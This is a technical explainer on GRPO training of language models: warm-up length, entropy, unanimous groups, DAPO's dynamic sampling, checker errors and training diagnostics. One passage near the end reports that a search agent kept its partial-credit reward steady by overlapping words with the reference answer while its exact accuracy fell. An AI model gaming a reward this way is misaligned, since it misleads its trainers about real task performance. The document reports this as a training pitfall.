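When p is small, p⁸ is negligible, so 1 − p = 0.5^(1/8) = 0.917 and p = 0.083. The threshold is 0.16 for groups of four, 0.042 for groups of 16 and 0.021 for groups of 32.

The share of unanimous groups rises gradually as the success rate falls past this threshold. With groups of eight, it is 47% at a success rate of 0.09 and 56% at 0.07. The threshold applies to a single prompt, but Aphale and Liu compare it with average accuracy.

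Every Qwen checkpoint started with an accuracy of about twice the threshold or more. If all problems were equally hard, 27% of groups would be all right or all wrong after one epoch of warm-up, and 19% after 5.8 epochs. Based on initial accuracy, the 5.8-epoch checkpoint should therefore have done better than the one-epoch checkpoint, but it did worse.

The chance that ten answers to a test problem are all wrong is 1 − the measured pass@10, even if the problems differ in difficulty. Before GRPO, this was 34% for the one-epoch checkpoint and 30% for the 5.8-epoch checkpoint, so the longest warm-up didn't start with more all-wrong groups on the test problems.

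### Does low entropy remove the learning signal?

The proposed explanation starts with low entropy, which makes the rollouts nearly identical. This pushes pass@1 towards zero, so in most groups every rollout is wrong and the update almost disappears. The model can't recover, and leftover optimizer momentum and weight decay (a setting that slowly shrinks the weights) make it worse.

Aphale and Liu's main example is one run from the 5.8-epoch checkpoint, in which pass@1 fell from 0.085 at step 50 to 0.020 at step 200. At 0.020, by the formula, 85% of groups are unanimous. They calculated this share from accuracy on the test problems rather than measuring it on the training problems.

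The timing doesn't fit this explanation. The checkpoint started at 0.187, so it had already lost more than half its accuracy by step 50, while it was still above the threshold. Most of its groups should have contained both right and wrong answers during that time.

Nearly identical rollouts also don't lower average accuracy by themselves. If a model that solves each problem 20% of the time started repeating just one of its usual answers to each, it would still solve about 20% of the problems.

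In that case pass@10 would equal pass@1, since ten identical answers are either all correct or all wrong. At step 200, pass@10 was 0.176, almost nine times the pass@1 of 0.020. That is close to the highest value possible with that pass@1, which is 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.183. The model gave about 16 correct answers in 800 attempts, and they came from at least eight different problems. Its wrong answers may have been very similar to one another, but it wasn't repeating one fixed answer per problem.

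A lost signal can't explain the fall from 0.085 to 0.020 either. With no KL penalty, a zero gradient leaves the model almost unchanged. At common settings, less than 1% of an old gradient's momentum remains after 50 steps. If GRPO used the same weight decay as the warm-up, 150 steps would shrink the weights by less than one part in a million.

The model could still improve after step 200, since its pass@10 rose to 0.331 by step 400. A lack of mixed groups may have slowed that recovery, but something else must have lowered accuracy.

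### What could lower accuracy?

The updates themselves may have made correct answers less likely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) finds that when GRPO lowers the probability of wrong answers, it can also lower the probability of correct ones, or cancel most of the increase they would otherwise get. The effect could be stronger after a long warm-up if correct and wrong programs then share more of their text.

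*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes a similar decline in models that use search tools. The probability the models assigned to correct answers stayed flat, then fell slowly, then dropped sharply after about 120 steps as the gradients grew very large. Unlike in the Qwen run, rewards kept rising during the slow decline, but the example shows that large gradients can make GRPO collapse.

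Another possibility is a fault that affects all problems, such as programs that run past the length limit or have the wrong format. This would fit the fact that the few remaining successes were spread over many problems. Aphale and Liu don't report how often either fault occurred.

They also tried two fixes, each with one seed. A KL penalty of 0.01 during GRPO lowered peak pass@10 from 0.824 to 0.684 for the one-epoch checkpoint and from 0.527 to 0.461 for the 5.8-epoch checkpoint. They didn't try other penalty strengths.

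The second repair was label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability on every token. This raised the 5.8-epoch checkpoint's initial pass@1 to 0.600, but pass@10 never exceeded 0.214 during GRPO. Pass@1 can't be higher than pass@10, so accuracy must have fallen by almost two-thirds within 50 steps. At a success rate of 0.600, fewer than 2% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. The worst result in the study therefore came from the Qwen starting point with the highest score under the formula.

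The initial accuracy tripled with label smoothing. It should have fallen if, as Aphale and Liu suggest, the smoothing moved probability to useless tokens. A fault in the measurement or the training set-up seems at least as likely an explanation, and is worth ruling out before drawing conclusions about entropy from this run.

### The larger evaluation

The researchers also tested the Qwen models before and after GRPO with 128 answers per problem:

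| Warm-up epochs | Pass@10 before GRPO | Pass@10 after GRPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.663 | 0.597 | −0.067 |
| 1.9 | 0.660 | 0.643 | −0.017 |
| 2.9 | 0.655 | 0.594 | −0.061 |
| 3.8 | 0.675 | 0.566 | −0.110 |
| 5.8 | 0.700 | 0.553 | −0.148 |

Pass@10 fell at every length of warm-up. For DeepSeek, it rose slightly at all four, by 0.003 to 0.024.

GRPO mainly improves pass@1, so a lower pass@10 doesn't mean that it failed completely. The one-epoch Qwen checkpoint's pass@1 rose from about 0.15 to around 0.3 during training. For the 5.8-epoch checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@10 fell.

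The larger evaluation supports the claim that long warm-up is harmful, but the gap between the shortest and longest warm-up is only 0.044, compared with 0.325 in the tests during training. More samples should reduce noise without changing the average score, yet the one-epoch model scores 0.597 here, compared with a peak of 0.806 during training. Picking the best of several noisy tests could explain only a small part of this difference. The paper doesn't explain the rest, so the order of the checkpoints is more trustworthy than the size of the effect.

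The top of the ranking also changes, with the 1.9-epoch checkpoint now doing best. This fits poorly with the paper's entropy test, which flags that checkpoint as risky because its entropy is 0.163 nats, below the threshold of 0.18.

Across the 15 combinations of Qwen checkpoint and seed, peak pass@10 had a rank correlation of 0.69 with entropy and −0.75 with initial pass@1. Entropy and initial pass@1 both changed as the warm-up got longer, so these correlations can't show which one mattered. The 3.8-epoch checkpoint had higher entropy than the 1.9- and 2.9-epoch checkpoints but did worse than both.

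### Predicting the final result in mathematics

Forty test problems and two models are a small basis for general advice. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) used more than a million GPU hours to train hundreds of models. They started from Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, and varied how many warm-up examples they used, which ones they chose, and how often the model saw them. They then trained each model with GRPO, using 16 sampled answers per problem, and measured accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

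For Llama, accuracy after warm-up explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after GRPO. The researchers compared it with two other predictors, pass@64 and generalization loss. Generalization loss is the supervised loss on worked solutions that the model hasn't trained on, and it rises when the model starts to memorise its training examples.

To test each predictor, Kang and colleagues fitted a straight line to some of the models and used it to predict the final accuracy of the others. The table shows the share of variation the predictions explained, averaged over 100 random splits.

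| Predictor | Llama, varying amount and repetition | Mistral, varying amount and repetition | Llama, varying choice of examples | Mistral, varying choice of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 after warm-up | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Generalization loss | 0.88 | 0.79 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Pass@64 after warm-up | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Generalization loss doesn't work for comparing different sets of examples, because it also depends on how closely the validation examples resemble each set. The exact numbers are noisy. The second column comes from only ten warmed-up models, and Llama's 0.64 is higher than the 43% from the original fit. But pass@64 beat pass@1 in all four comparisons.

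Pass@64 probably predicts well because it reflects how many problems the model can solve at least occasionally, and GRPO can reinforce only the correct answers it samples. Pass@1 can rise because the model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve, which leaves GRPO less to improve.

Mistral's accuracy after warm-up kept improving for up to four passes through the examples, but its accuracy after GRPO stopped improving after two. Qwen3's accuracy after GRPO fell as the warm-up got longer, even though the warm-up alone raised accuracy well above the base model's. In some experiments, GRPO worked better without warm-up.

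In most experiments, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after GRPO. Models trained on only the shortest worked solutions learned them quickly and scored well after warm-up, but often ended up worse after GRPO than models trained on solutions of varied length.

For Llama, pass@1 still had a positive rank correlation of 0.75 with the final result, compared with −0.75 for Aphale and Liu's Qwen checkpoints. Some of the Llama models had very little warm-up, and more training improves both measures for such models. The Qwen checkpoints had all completed a full epoch and covered only a narrow range of accuracy. Initial accuracy can therefore help identify models with too little warm-up, but it can be misleading when used to identify those with too much.

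On the Qwen checkpoints, pass@64 did differ in the right direction: it was 0.932 after one epoch and 0.897 after 5.8. But on 40 problems, that is a difference of about one and a half problems, which is too small to rely on.

### Large gradients and little improvement

Lost diversity can also limit what GRPO learns without making the gradients vanish. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two and 32 epochs of warm-up on the mathematics model EvoLM-4B. The longer warm-up cut entropy from 0.184 to 0.024, a much bigger drop than in the Qwen experiment. Initial accuracy on MATH-500 hardly changed, from 15.2% to 15.8%.

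After GRPO with groups of eight, average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 9.1% to 17.0% for the two-epoch model and from 10.0% to 14.9% for the 32-epoch model. The 32-epoch model learned less, but it didn't collapse. Its gradients were larger than the two-epoch model's throughout training, but its weights moved less and its reward improved less. Liu and colleagues suggest that long warm-up leaves the model in a sharply curved region of the loss, so large gradients don't lead to useful changes.

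They then tried to undo some of the warm-up. They averaged the 32-epoch model's weights with those of the base model and reset the small set of neurons that contributed most to its overconfident choices. This reduced initial accuracy from 10.0% to 5.4%, but GRPO then raised it to 17.5%, compared with 14.9% without the repair. With weight averaging alone, GRPO reached 17.0%.

This is some of the clearest evidence that a model with higher initial accuracy can end up with lower final accuracy. Both GRPO runs started from versions of the same overtrained model, and the one with about half the initial accuracy finished higher. The repair changed the model's weights as well as its entropy, so the comparison doesn't show that entropy alone caused the difference.

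*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that stronger warm-up checkpoints can perform worse after identical reinforcement learning, but explains this differently. The warm-up examples usually come from another model, while reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers. The paper's method weights parts of the examples differently during warm-up to reduce this mismatch. It improved pass@8 after reinforcement learning by up to 30 percentage points on the 2025 AIME, so how a warm-up uses its examples can matter as well as how long it lasts.

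### A middle window for building regulations

Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, found that an intermediate length of warm-up worked best on a different task. They trained Mistral 7B to turn Singapore's building regulations into outlines of programs that check whether a building complies. They used 664 training examples and 68 test regulations, and started GRPO from checkpoints with 4 to 14 epochs of warm-up.

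Their main measure was the number of changes needed to turn the model's outline into the reference outline, so lower is better.

| Warm-up epochs | Changes needed before GRPO | Changes needed after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.7 | 30.5 |
| 6 | 33.0 | 28.1 |
| 8 | 25.9 | 22.2 |
| 10 | 29.2 | 23.0 |
| 12 | 24.4 | almost unchanged |

GRPO worked best after eight to 10 warm-up epochs and added little after 12 or 14. This fits the pattern in entropy, which stayed high at four epochs and moderate at eight and 10, but at 12 and 14 fell almost to zero in the later part of long answers.

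The benefit of stopping within this window was modest. After 12 epochs, warm-up alone reached 24.4, 2.2 changes behind the best result with GRPO. The 10-epoch checkpoint improved the most, by 21%, but it started from a worse score than the checkpoints on either side of it, so some of that improvement could be recovery from an unusually bad start. The eight-epoch checkpoint improved by 14% and finished slightly ahead of the 10-epoch one.

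The threshold for unanimous groups doesn't apply directly here because the reward wasn't binary. It measured how much of the reference outline the model reproduced, so two wrong outlines could earn different scores. If the outlines in a group became nearly identical, though, GRPO would still have little to compare.

Eight epochs would be a lot in the coding experiment, where results were already getting worse by 2.9 epochs. The building study had far fewer examples, and its model was still learning the basic task at the early checkpoints. The number of epochs used in one project is therefore a poor guide for another.

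### When a longer warm-up helps

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, argue against stopping warm-up early. They warmed up Qwen2.5-7B on as many as 889,000 different worked solutions and switched to reinforcement learning at various points. From each training curve, they estimated the highest accuracy reinforcement learning could reach. The estimate was 80.7% for an early switch and 84.0% for a switch after the warm-up had levelled off.

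These ceilings are extrapolations, but measured results for the smaller Llama3.2-3B agree with them. Its best accuracy was 65.5% when warm-up stopped early and 70.4% when it continued until the validation loss levelled off.

Ding and colleagues recommend switching when the validation loss is within 2% of its minimum. On one set of easier examples, the best point to switch came slightly later, when the loss had begun to rise again. Once the loss was at least 10% above its minimum, the estimated ceiling fell quickly.

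This is consistent with the harm that long warm-up did to Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. A long warm-up on hundreds of thousands of different solutions trains the model on many ways to solve problems, while repeating 5,000 solutions mostly raises the probability it assigns to their wording.

Other models tolerate heavy warm-up. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) ran reinforcement learning from four checkpoints between 1,000 and 4,000 warm-up steps. Results improved sharply at about 2,000 steps and stayed strong even when the model closely fitted its examples.

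*SignalReasoner* (2026) took a more cautious approach with a 3-billion-parameter model for problems in wireless communication. Validation loss fell from 1.01 to 0.684 and then rose to about 0.71. The team used an intermediate checkpoint because they thought the final one had become too certain to explore. The final checkpoint's loss was only 4% above the minimum, which Ding and colleagues might have accepted.

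### Choosing a checkpoint

The evidence supports saving several checkpoints and comparing them on the problems that GRPO will use. Validation loss is a quick first filter. If it is still falling quickly, the model probably needs more warm-up, and if it has clearly risen, an earlier checkpoint is safer. Verma similarly recommends stopping when the loss and the accuracy on individual tokens flatten. But training loss can keep falling long after extra warm-up stops helping, as it did for EvoLM-4B, from 0.111 at two epochs to 0.002 at 32.

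The next step is to sample answers to a few hundred GRPO prompts at the temperature that GRPO will use. If c of n answers to a prompt are correct, an unbiased estimate of its chance of producing a mixed group of size G is

1 − [C(n − c, G) + C(c, G)] / C(n, G)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b answers from a, or zero if b is larger than a. With two correct answers out of 16 and groups of eight, this gives 77%. Putting the estimated success rate of 2/16 into the usual formula would give only 66%, because that counts the sampling error twice. Averaging the estimate over prompts gives the expected share of mixed groups.

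This share can rule out a checkpoint that would give GRPO almost nothing to learn from, but it isn't a good way to rank the others. Ranking the Qwen checkpoints by it would probably have put the 5.8-epoch one slightly ahead, because it had the fewest all-wrong groups. Pass@64 is a better guide among checkpoints with enough mixed groups. Comparing whole answers can also show whether the model still tries different approaches, which first-token entropy can't.

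If two checkpoints remain close, the most direct test is a short GRPO run from each. On Qwen, runs from the best and worst starting points were already clearly apart at step 50, but Kang and colleagues warn that the model that improves fastest at first doesn't always finish highest.

No single entropy value or number of epochs has worked across these models, so how much initial accuracy to give up for more diversity remains a matter of judgement. It depends partly on how long GRPO will run, since a short run leaves less time to catch up from a lower start. It also depends on how repetitive the available examples are, and on whether the goal is one reliable answer or at least one success in many attempts.

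## Starting near certainty: DAPO and solved prompts

Warm-up and GRPO both raise success rates, so a successful run ends up with many prompts that the model always gets right. These prompts give GRPO as little to learn from as prompts the model always gets wrong. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a large training run and introduces dynamic sampling to address it.

The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on 17,000 competition problems, sampling 16 answers to each of 512 prompts per batch. Ordinary GRPO reached 30% on the 2024 AIME, well below the 47% DeepSeek had reported for the same base model. During training, the share of prompts with all 16 answers correct kept rising, so fewer prompts in each batch contributed to the update.

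This model started near 0% on the AIME, and the solved prompts built up later. In *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, Xu and Ding (2025) started with a much stronger model, Qwen3-8B, which already averaged 48.1% on five hard mathematics benchmarks. They trained it on the English problems from the same dataset. With groups of eight, about 60% of the answers were in unanimous groups at first, and over 80% later in training. GRPO still raised the benchmark average to 55.7%. Each batch had 256 prompts, so even with 80% of groups unanimous, about 50 were mixed.

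Fewer mixed groups also make the update noisier. If the groups are otherwise similar, the noise-to-signal ratio is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of mixed groups, so a fall from 400 mixed groups to 100 doubles the ratio.

### How dynamic sampling works

Dynamic sampling keeps the number of mixed groups constant:

1. The model answers each prompt in a batch 16 times, and the checker marks the answers.
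2. The trainer discards every prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong, along with its whole group.
3. The remaining groups go into a buffer. If it holds too few, the trainer samples more prompts and repeats the first two steps.
4. Once the buffer is full, the trainer calculates the advantages within each group as usual and updates the model.

The filter counts correct answers and ignores other differences in reward. DAPO also deducts up to one point from answers that are too long, so an all-correct group with answers of different lengths could have produced an update, but the filter removes the group.

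The paper's main table adds DAPO's changes to GRPO one at a time:

| Training method | 2024 AIME |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + a higher upper limit for clipping | 38% |
| + a gradual penalty for long answers | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

Dynamic sampling added eight of the 20 points, more than any other change. But it was the last change added, and its effect might have been different without the other four. The AIME has only 30 problems, so eight points is about two and a half problems. The table also gives only one score per method.

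Other experiments found smaller gains. Bae and colleagues' 3B model gained 1.8 points from the same kind of filter. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared DAPO with GRPO on the same 17,000 problems. DAPO's changes together raised the average over seven benchmarks by 0.9 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 3.8 points for Qwen3-8B-Base.

DAPO reached its score with half as many updates as DeepSeek's run. However, Xu and Ding point out that such counts omit the extra rounds of sampling, and that a run can need several rounds per update. The DAPO team found that the extra sampling hardly changed total training time. Their system spends most of its generation time waiting for the longest answers, so generation time grows more slowly than the number of prompts. The model also needed fewer updates to reach the same accuracy.

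### Seven right answers and one wrong

Suppose the model gets seven of eight answers right. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is √7/8 = 0.331, so the advantages are:

- each correct answer: (1 − 0.875)/0.331 = +0.38
- the wrong answer: (0 − 0.875)/0.331 = −2.65

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the one wrong answer gets a large negative advantage that balances the positive advantages of the seven correct ones. In a group of 16 with one wrong answer, that answer's advantage is −3.87.

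The model can therefore still learn from a rare failure. The update lowers the probability of the text that distinguishes the wrong answer from the correct ones, while much of the effect on text they share cancels out. Bay and Yearick's formula multiplies the score difference by 0.331, the same factor as for a group with one right answer and seven wrong.

In *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) observed these advantages while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH. As accuracy rose, most answers had advantages close to zero, while the few wrong ones had large negative advantages. They call this "advantage contraction" and attribute the weaker learning signal partly to the shrinking advantages of correct answers. But those advantages shrink because more correct answers in each group share the same total push. The batch's overall signal fades mainly because most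 groups no longer contain a wrong answer. With groups of eight and a success rate of 0.99, only 7.7% of groups contain both right and wrong answers, and the average factor is 5.6% of its value at a success rate of 0.5.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the model became almost certain of its tokens in both correct and incorrect answers. This low entropy can weaken the update further, so a large negative advantage doesn't guarantee a large change in the model.

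### The price of a mixed group

Xu and Ding calculate how many answers a trainer needs, on average, to see both outcomes on one prompt. The first answer is correct with probability p, and the trainer then waits for a wrong one, which takes 1/(1 − p) further answers on average. Otherwise the first answer is wrong, and the wait for a correct one takes 1/p. The expected total is

p(1 + 1/(1 − p)) + (1 − p)(1 + 1/p) = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1

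This is 3 at p = 0.5 and 100 at p = 0.99 or 0.01.

DAPO discards the group and moves on to another prompt, but their account of what its method requires assumes that the trainer keeps sampling the same prompt. The next table compares the two approaches for prompts that all have the same success rate.

| Success rate | Mixed groups of 16 in a batch of 512 | Answers per mixed group, discarding groups of 16 | Answers until one prompt shows both outcomes |
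|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 512 | 16 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 417 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 76 | 108 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 8 | 1,008 | 1,000 |

When the success rate is near 1, the two methods need almost the same amount of sampling, because both mainly have to sample until a failure appears. On a varied dataset, DAPO's method needs less sampling than the lower rows suggest. If half the prompts have a success rate of 0.99 and the other half 0.5, the trainer samples about 1.7 groups for each one it keeps, and 87% of the groups it keeps come from the prompts with a success rate of 0.5.

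Xu and Ding avoid this problem by not using groups. Their method compares each answer with a running estimate of the prompt's success rate, so it can learn from a single answer. It also samples half-solved prompts more often. Their Qwen3-8B averaged 56.0% with this method and 55.7% with GRPO. The gap widened to 63.8% against 60.4% when they took the most common of 32 answers to each problem. GRPO's unanimous groups therefore seem to have lowered this model's average accuracy only slightly, though both methods might have improved more on harder problems.

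### When the checker makes the mistake

At high success rates, a larger share of the answers marked wrong can be mistakes by the checker. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers. If the model's true success rate is 0.5, about 1% of the rejected answers are actually correct. At 0.99, about half are, and each of these correct answers can get a large negative advantage.

Dynamic sampling can make this worse. If the model always solves a prompt, its group can be mixed only when the checker makes a mistake, so every group for that prompt that passes the filter pushes the model in the wrong direction. *DAPO* reduced this risk by rewriting its problems so that every answer is a whole number. Verma recommends comparing answers by value, because a checker that compares text will reject 1/2 when the reference answer is 0.5.

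### Prompts that stay unsolved

Filtering refills the batch, but it doesn't help the model solve prompts it always gets wrong. Those prompts stay in the dataset and can come up again, but each new answer has the same small chance of being correct.

In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that many of these prompts just need more samples. On one set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was right in 26.5% of single attempts, but it solved 81.3% of the problems at least once when given 256 attempts at each.

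They found a similar effect at the upper end, where the share of problems with only correct answers fell from 35.3% with four attempts to 10.2% with 256. These figures must come from a later checkpoint that they also tested, since a model that is right 26.5% of the time can't get all four answers right on 35.3% of problems. About 70% of the all-correct groups of four therefore came from problems that the model would fail at least once in 256 attempts. But a model that fails a problem once in 256 attempts can improve by only about 0.4 percentage points on it, so extra samples are usually more useful on hard problems.

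Their method, Reinforce-Ada, gives hard prompts more rollouts. One version estimates each prompt's success rate, p, from earlier results, weighting recent ones more heavily, and samples a number of answers proportional to 1/√p. The estimate never reaches zero, so a run of failures doesn't permanently remove a prompt. The method also multiplies the advantages by about 1/√p. Together, these steps approximate training to maximize the average of ln p, which gives much more weight to improvements on hard prompts.

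For example, with a budget of 20 answers for two prompts whose success rates are 0.04 and 0.64, the method gives 16 answers to the harder prompt and four to the easier one. Compared with ten each, this raises the harder prompt's chance of a mixed group from 34% to 48% and lowers the easier prompt's chance from 99% to 82%. The expected number of mixed groups hardly changes, but more of them come from the harder prompt. The method gives a solved prompt few answers, whereas DAPO samples a full group for it and then discards the group.

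A simpler version keeps sampling each prompt until it has collected a set number of correct answers, which takes longer on hard prompts. Xiong and colleagues report that their methods learned up to twice as fast as GRPO with the same total number of samples. Extra sampling helps little when success is extremely rare. At a success rate of 0.0001, 256 answers have only a 2.5% chance of including a correct one.

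### Does filtering hold learning back?

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) found that DAPO worked best without dynamic sampling. Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With groups of eight, accuracy peaked around step 75, and from then on the run with dynamic sampling did worse than the run without it. Dynamic sampling also added more than 25% to the time per step.

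Lian suggests that the filter can remove all the correct answers to a prompt, so that the best wrong answer gets a positive advantage. This can't happen in DAPO, because its filter keeps or discards whole groups of answers. Every group it keeps contains a correct answer, and with binary rewards every wrong answer in that group gets a negative advantage. Either Lian's implementation works differently or there is another reason for the result.

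One possible explanation is that unanimous groups normally slow training as the model masters its prompts. They count as zeros in the batch average, so the reward-driven gradient shrinks as they become more common. Filtering them out keeps the gradient large, but it then comes from the few prompts that still produce mixed groups, which could lead to overfitting or give more weight to checker mistakes. An optimizer such as AdamW would offset part of this difference in gradient size, and Lian's experiment doesn't test the explanation.

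Gan and colleagues make a different criticism, that filtering amplifies the penalty for wrong answers on hard prompts more than the reward for right ones. They compare an answer's average advantage over all groups with its average over mixed groups only. Restricting the average to mixed groups multiplies it by

- 1/(1 − pᴳ⁻¹) for correct answers
- 1/(1 − (1 − p)ᴳ⁻¹) for wrong answers

At p = 0.1 with groups of eight, these factors are 1.00 and 1.92. The formulas are correct, but they don't show that filtering changes the balance between right and wrong answers. The second factor is large because 48% of wrong answers are in all-wrong groups, where the advantage is zero. Leaving out those zeros raises the average size of the advantage for wrong answers, but the advantages within each mixed group stay the same and still add up to zero.

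In the same example, filtering also raises the share of correct answers from 10% to 17.6% and lowers the share of wrong ones from 90% to 82.4%. Multiplying each average advantage by its share gives the total push up and the total push down, and both grow by a factor of 1.76. Filtering therefore gives the prompt's mixed groups more weight in the batch without strengthening the push down relative to the push up.

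Gan and colleagues' remedy may still be useful. It doubles the advantage of correct answers when fewer than half the answers in a group are right. Average accuracy rose from 34.6% with DAPO to 39.6% for Qwen3-4B-Base, and from 41.5% to 46.9% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Doubling these advantages does change the balance, because it pushes the model further towards its own rare correct answers, much like supervised training on them. That could explain the gain even if dynamic sampling has no flaw. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the researchers report each method's best checkpoint and used the 2024 AIME, one of the seven benchmarks, for validation.

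### Harder problems or a finer reward

More supervised warm-up can't restore the signal on solved prompts, because it makes correct answers even more likely. Raising the success rate from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the share of groups of 16 that are mixed from 15% to 1.6%. Harder problems lower the success rate. At 0.7, almost every group is mixed, and the model also has much more room to improve.

A finer-grained reward can help too, but only if it distinguishes between answers that the binary reward marks correct. Partial credit for mathematics usually doesn't, since every correct answer still gets full marks. Verma discusses a more suitable case, in which a model draws a box around an object in a picture and the reward is how closely that box overlaps the correct one. If a binary reward gave 1 to any overlap above 0.5, eight boxes with overlaps between 0.6 and 0.9 would all score the same. If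 the reward were the overlap itself, the most accurate box would get the largest advantage.

Finer rewards also give the model more ways to raise its score without doing the task better. Verma's search agent earned partial credit when its answer shared words with the reference answer. Its reward stayed around 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. GRPO adds to the risk because it divides by the standard deviation, which amplifies trivial differences between correct answers.

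### What to log

Verma recommends recording, from the first step, the share of groups whose answers are all right and the share whose answers are all wrong. If most groups are all right, the model needs harder data. If most are all wrong, it needs easier problems or a supervised warm-up.

A training run can be healthy even when a large share of its steps provide no learning signal. Verma nearly stopped training a 32-billion-parameter model because about 70% of its steps had zero reward and zero loss. Every answer in those steps was wrong, but the model was still learning from the remaining steps, which had an average reward of 0.48.

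In one run on GSM8K with groups of eight, GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 81.7% to 93.0% in 50 steps and to 94.6% by step 100. After another 150 steps it was 94.9%, a gain of about three test questions. Verma concludes that the run should have stopped earlier. The model learned despite its high initial accuracy, but it had little left to gain after the first 50 steps.

At 94.6% accuracy, at least 64% of groups of eight must be unanimous, however well training has gone. So high accuracy is an exception to Verma's suggestion that groups still vary when a model has reached its ceiling and that mostly unanimous groups mean the reward has stopped working. Separate counts of all-correct and all-wrong groups are more useful, because they distinguish a model that has solved its prompts from one that can't solve them.

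With dynamic sampling, the trainer has to count unanimous groups before filtering them out. The remaining groups all contain both right and wrong answers, so a count taken after filtering would be zero even if the model had solved nearly all its prompts.
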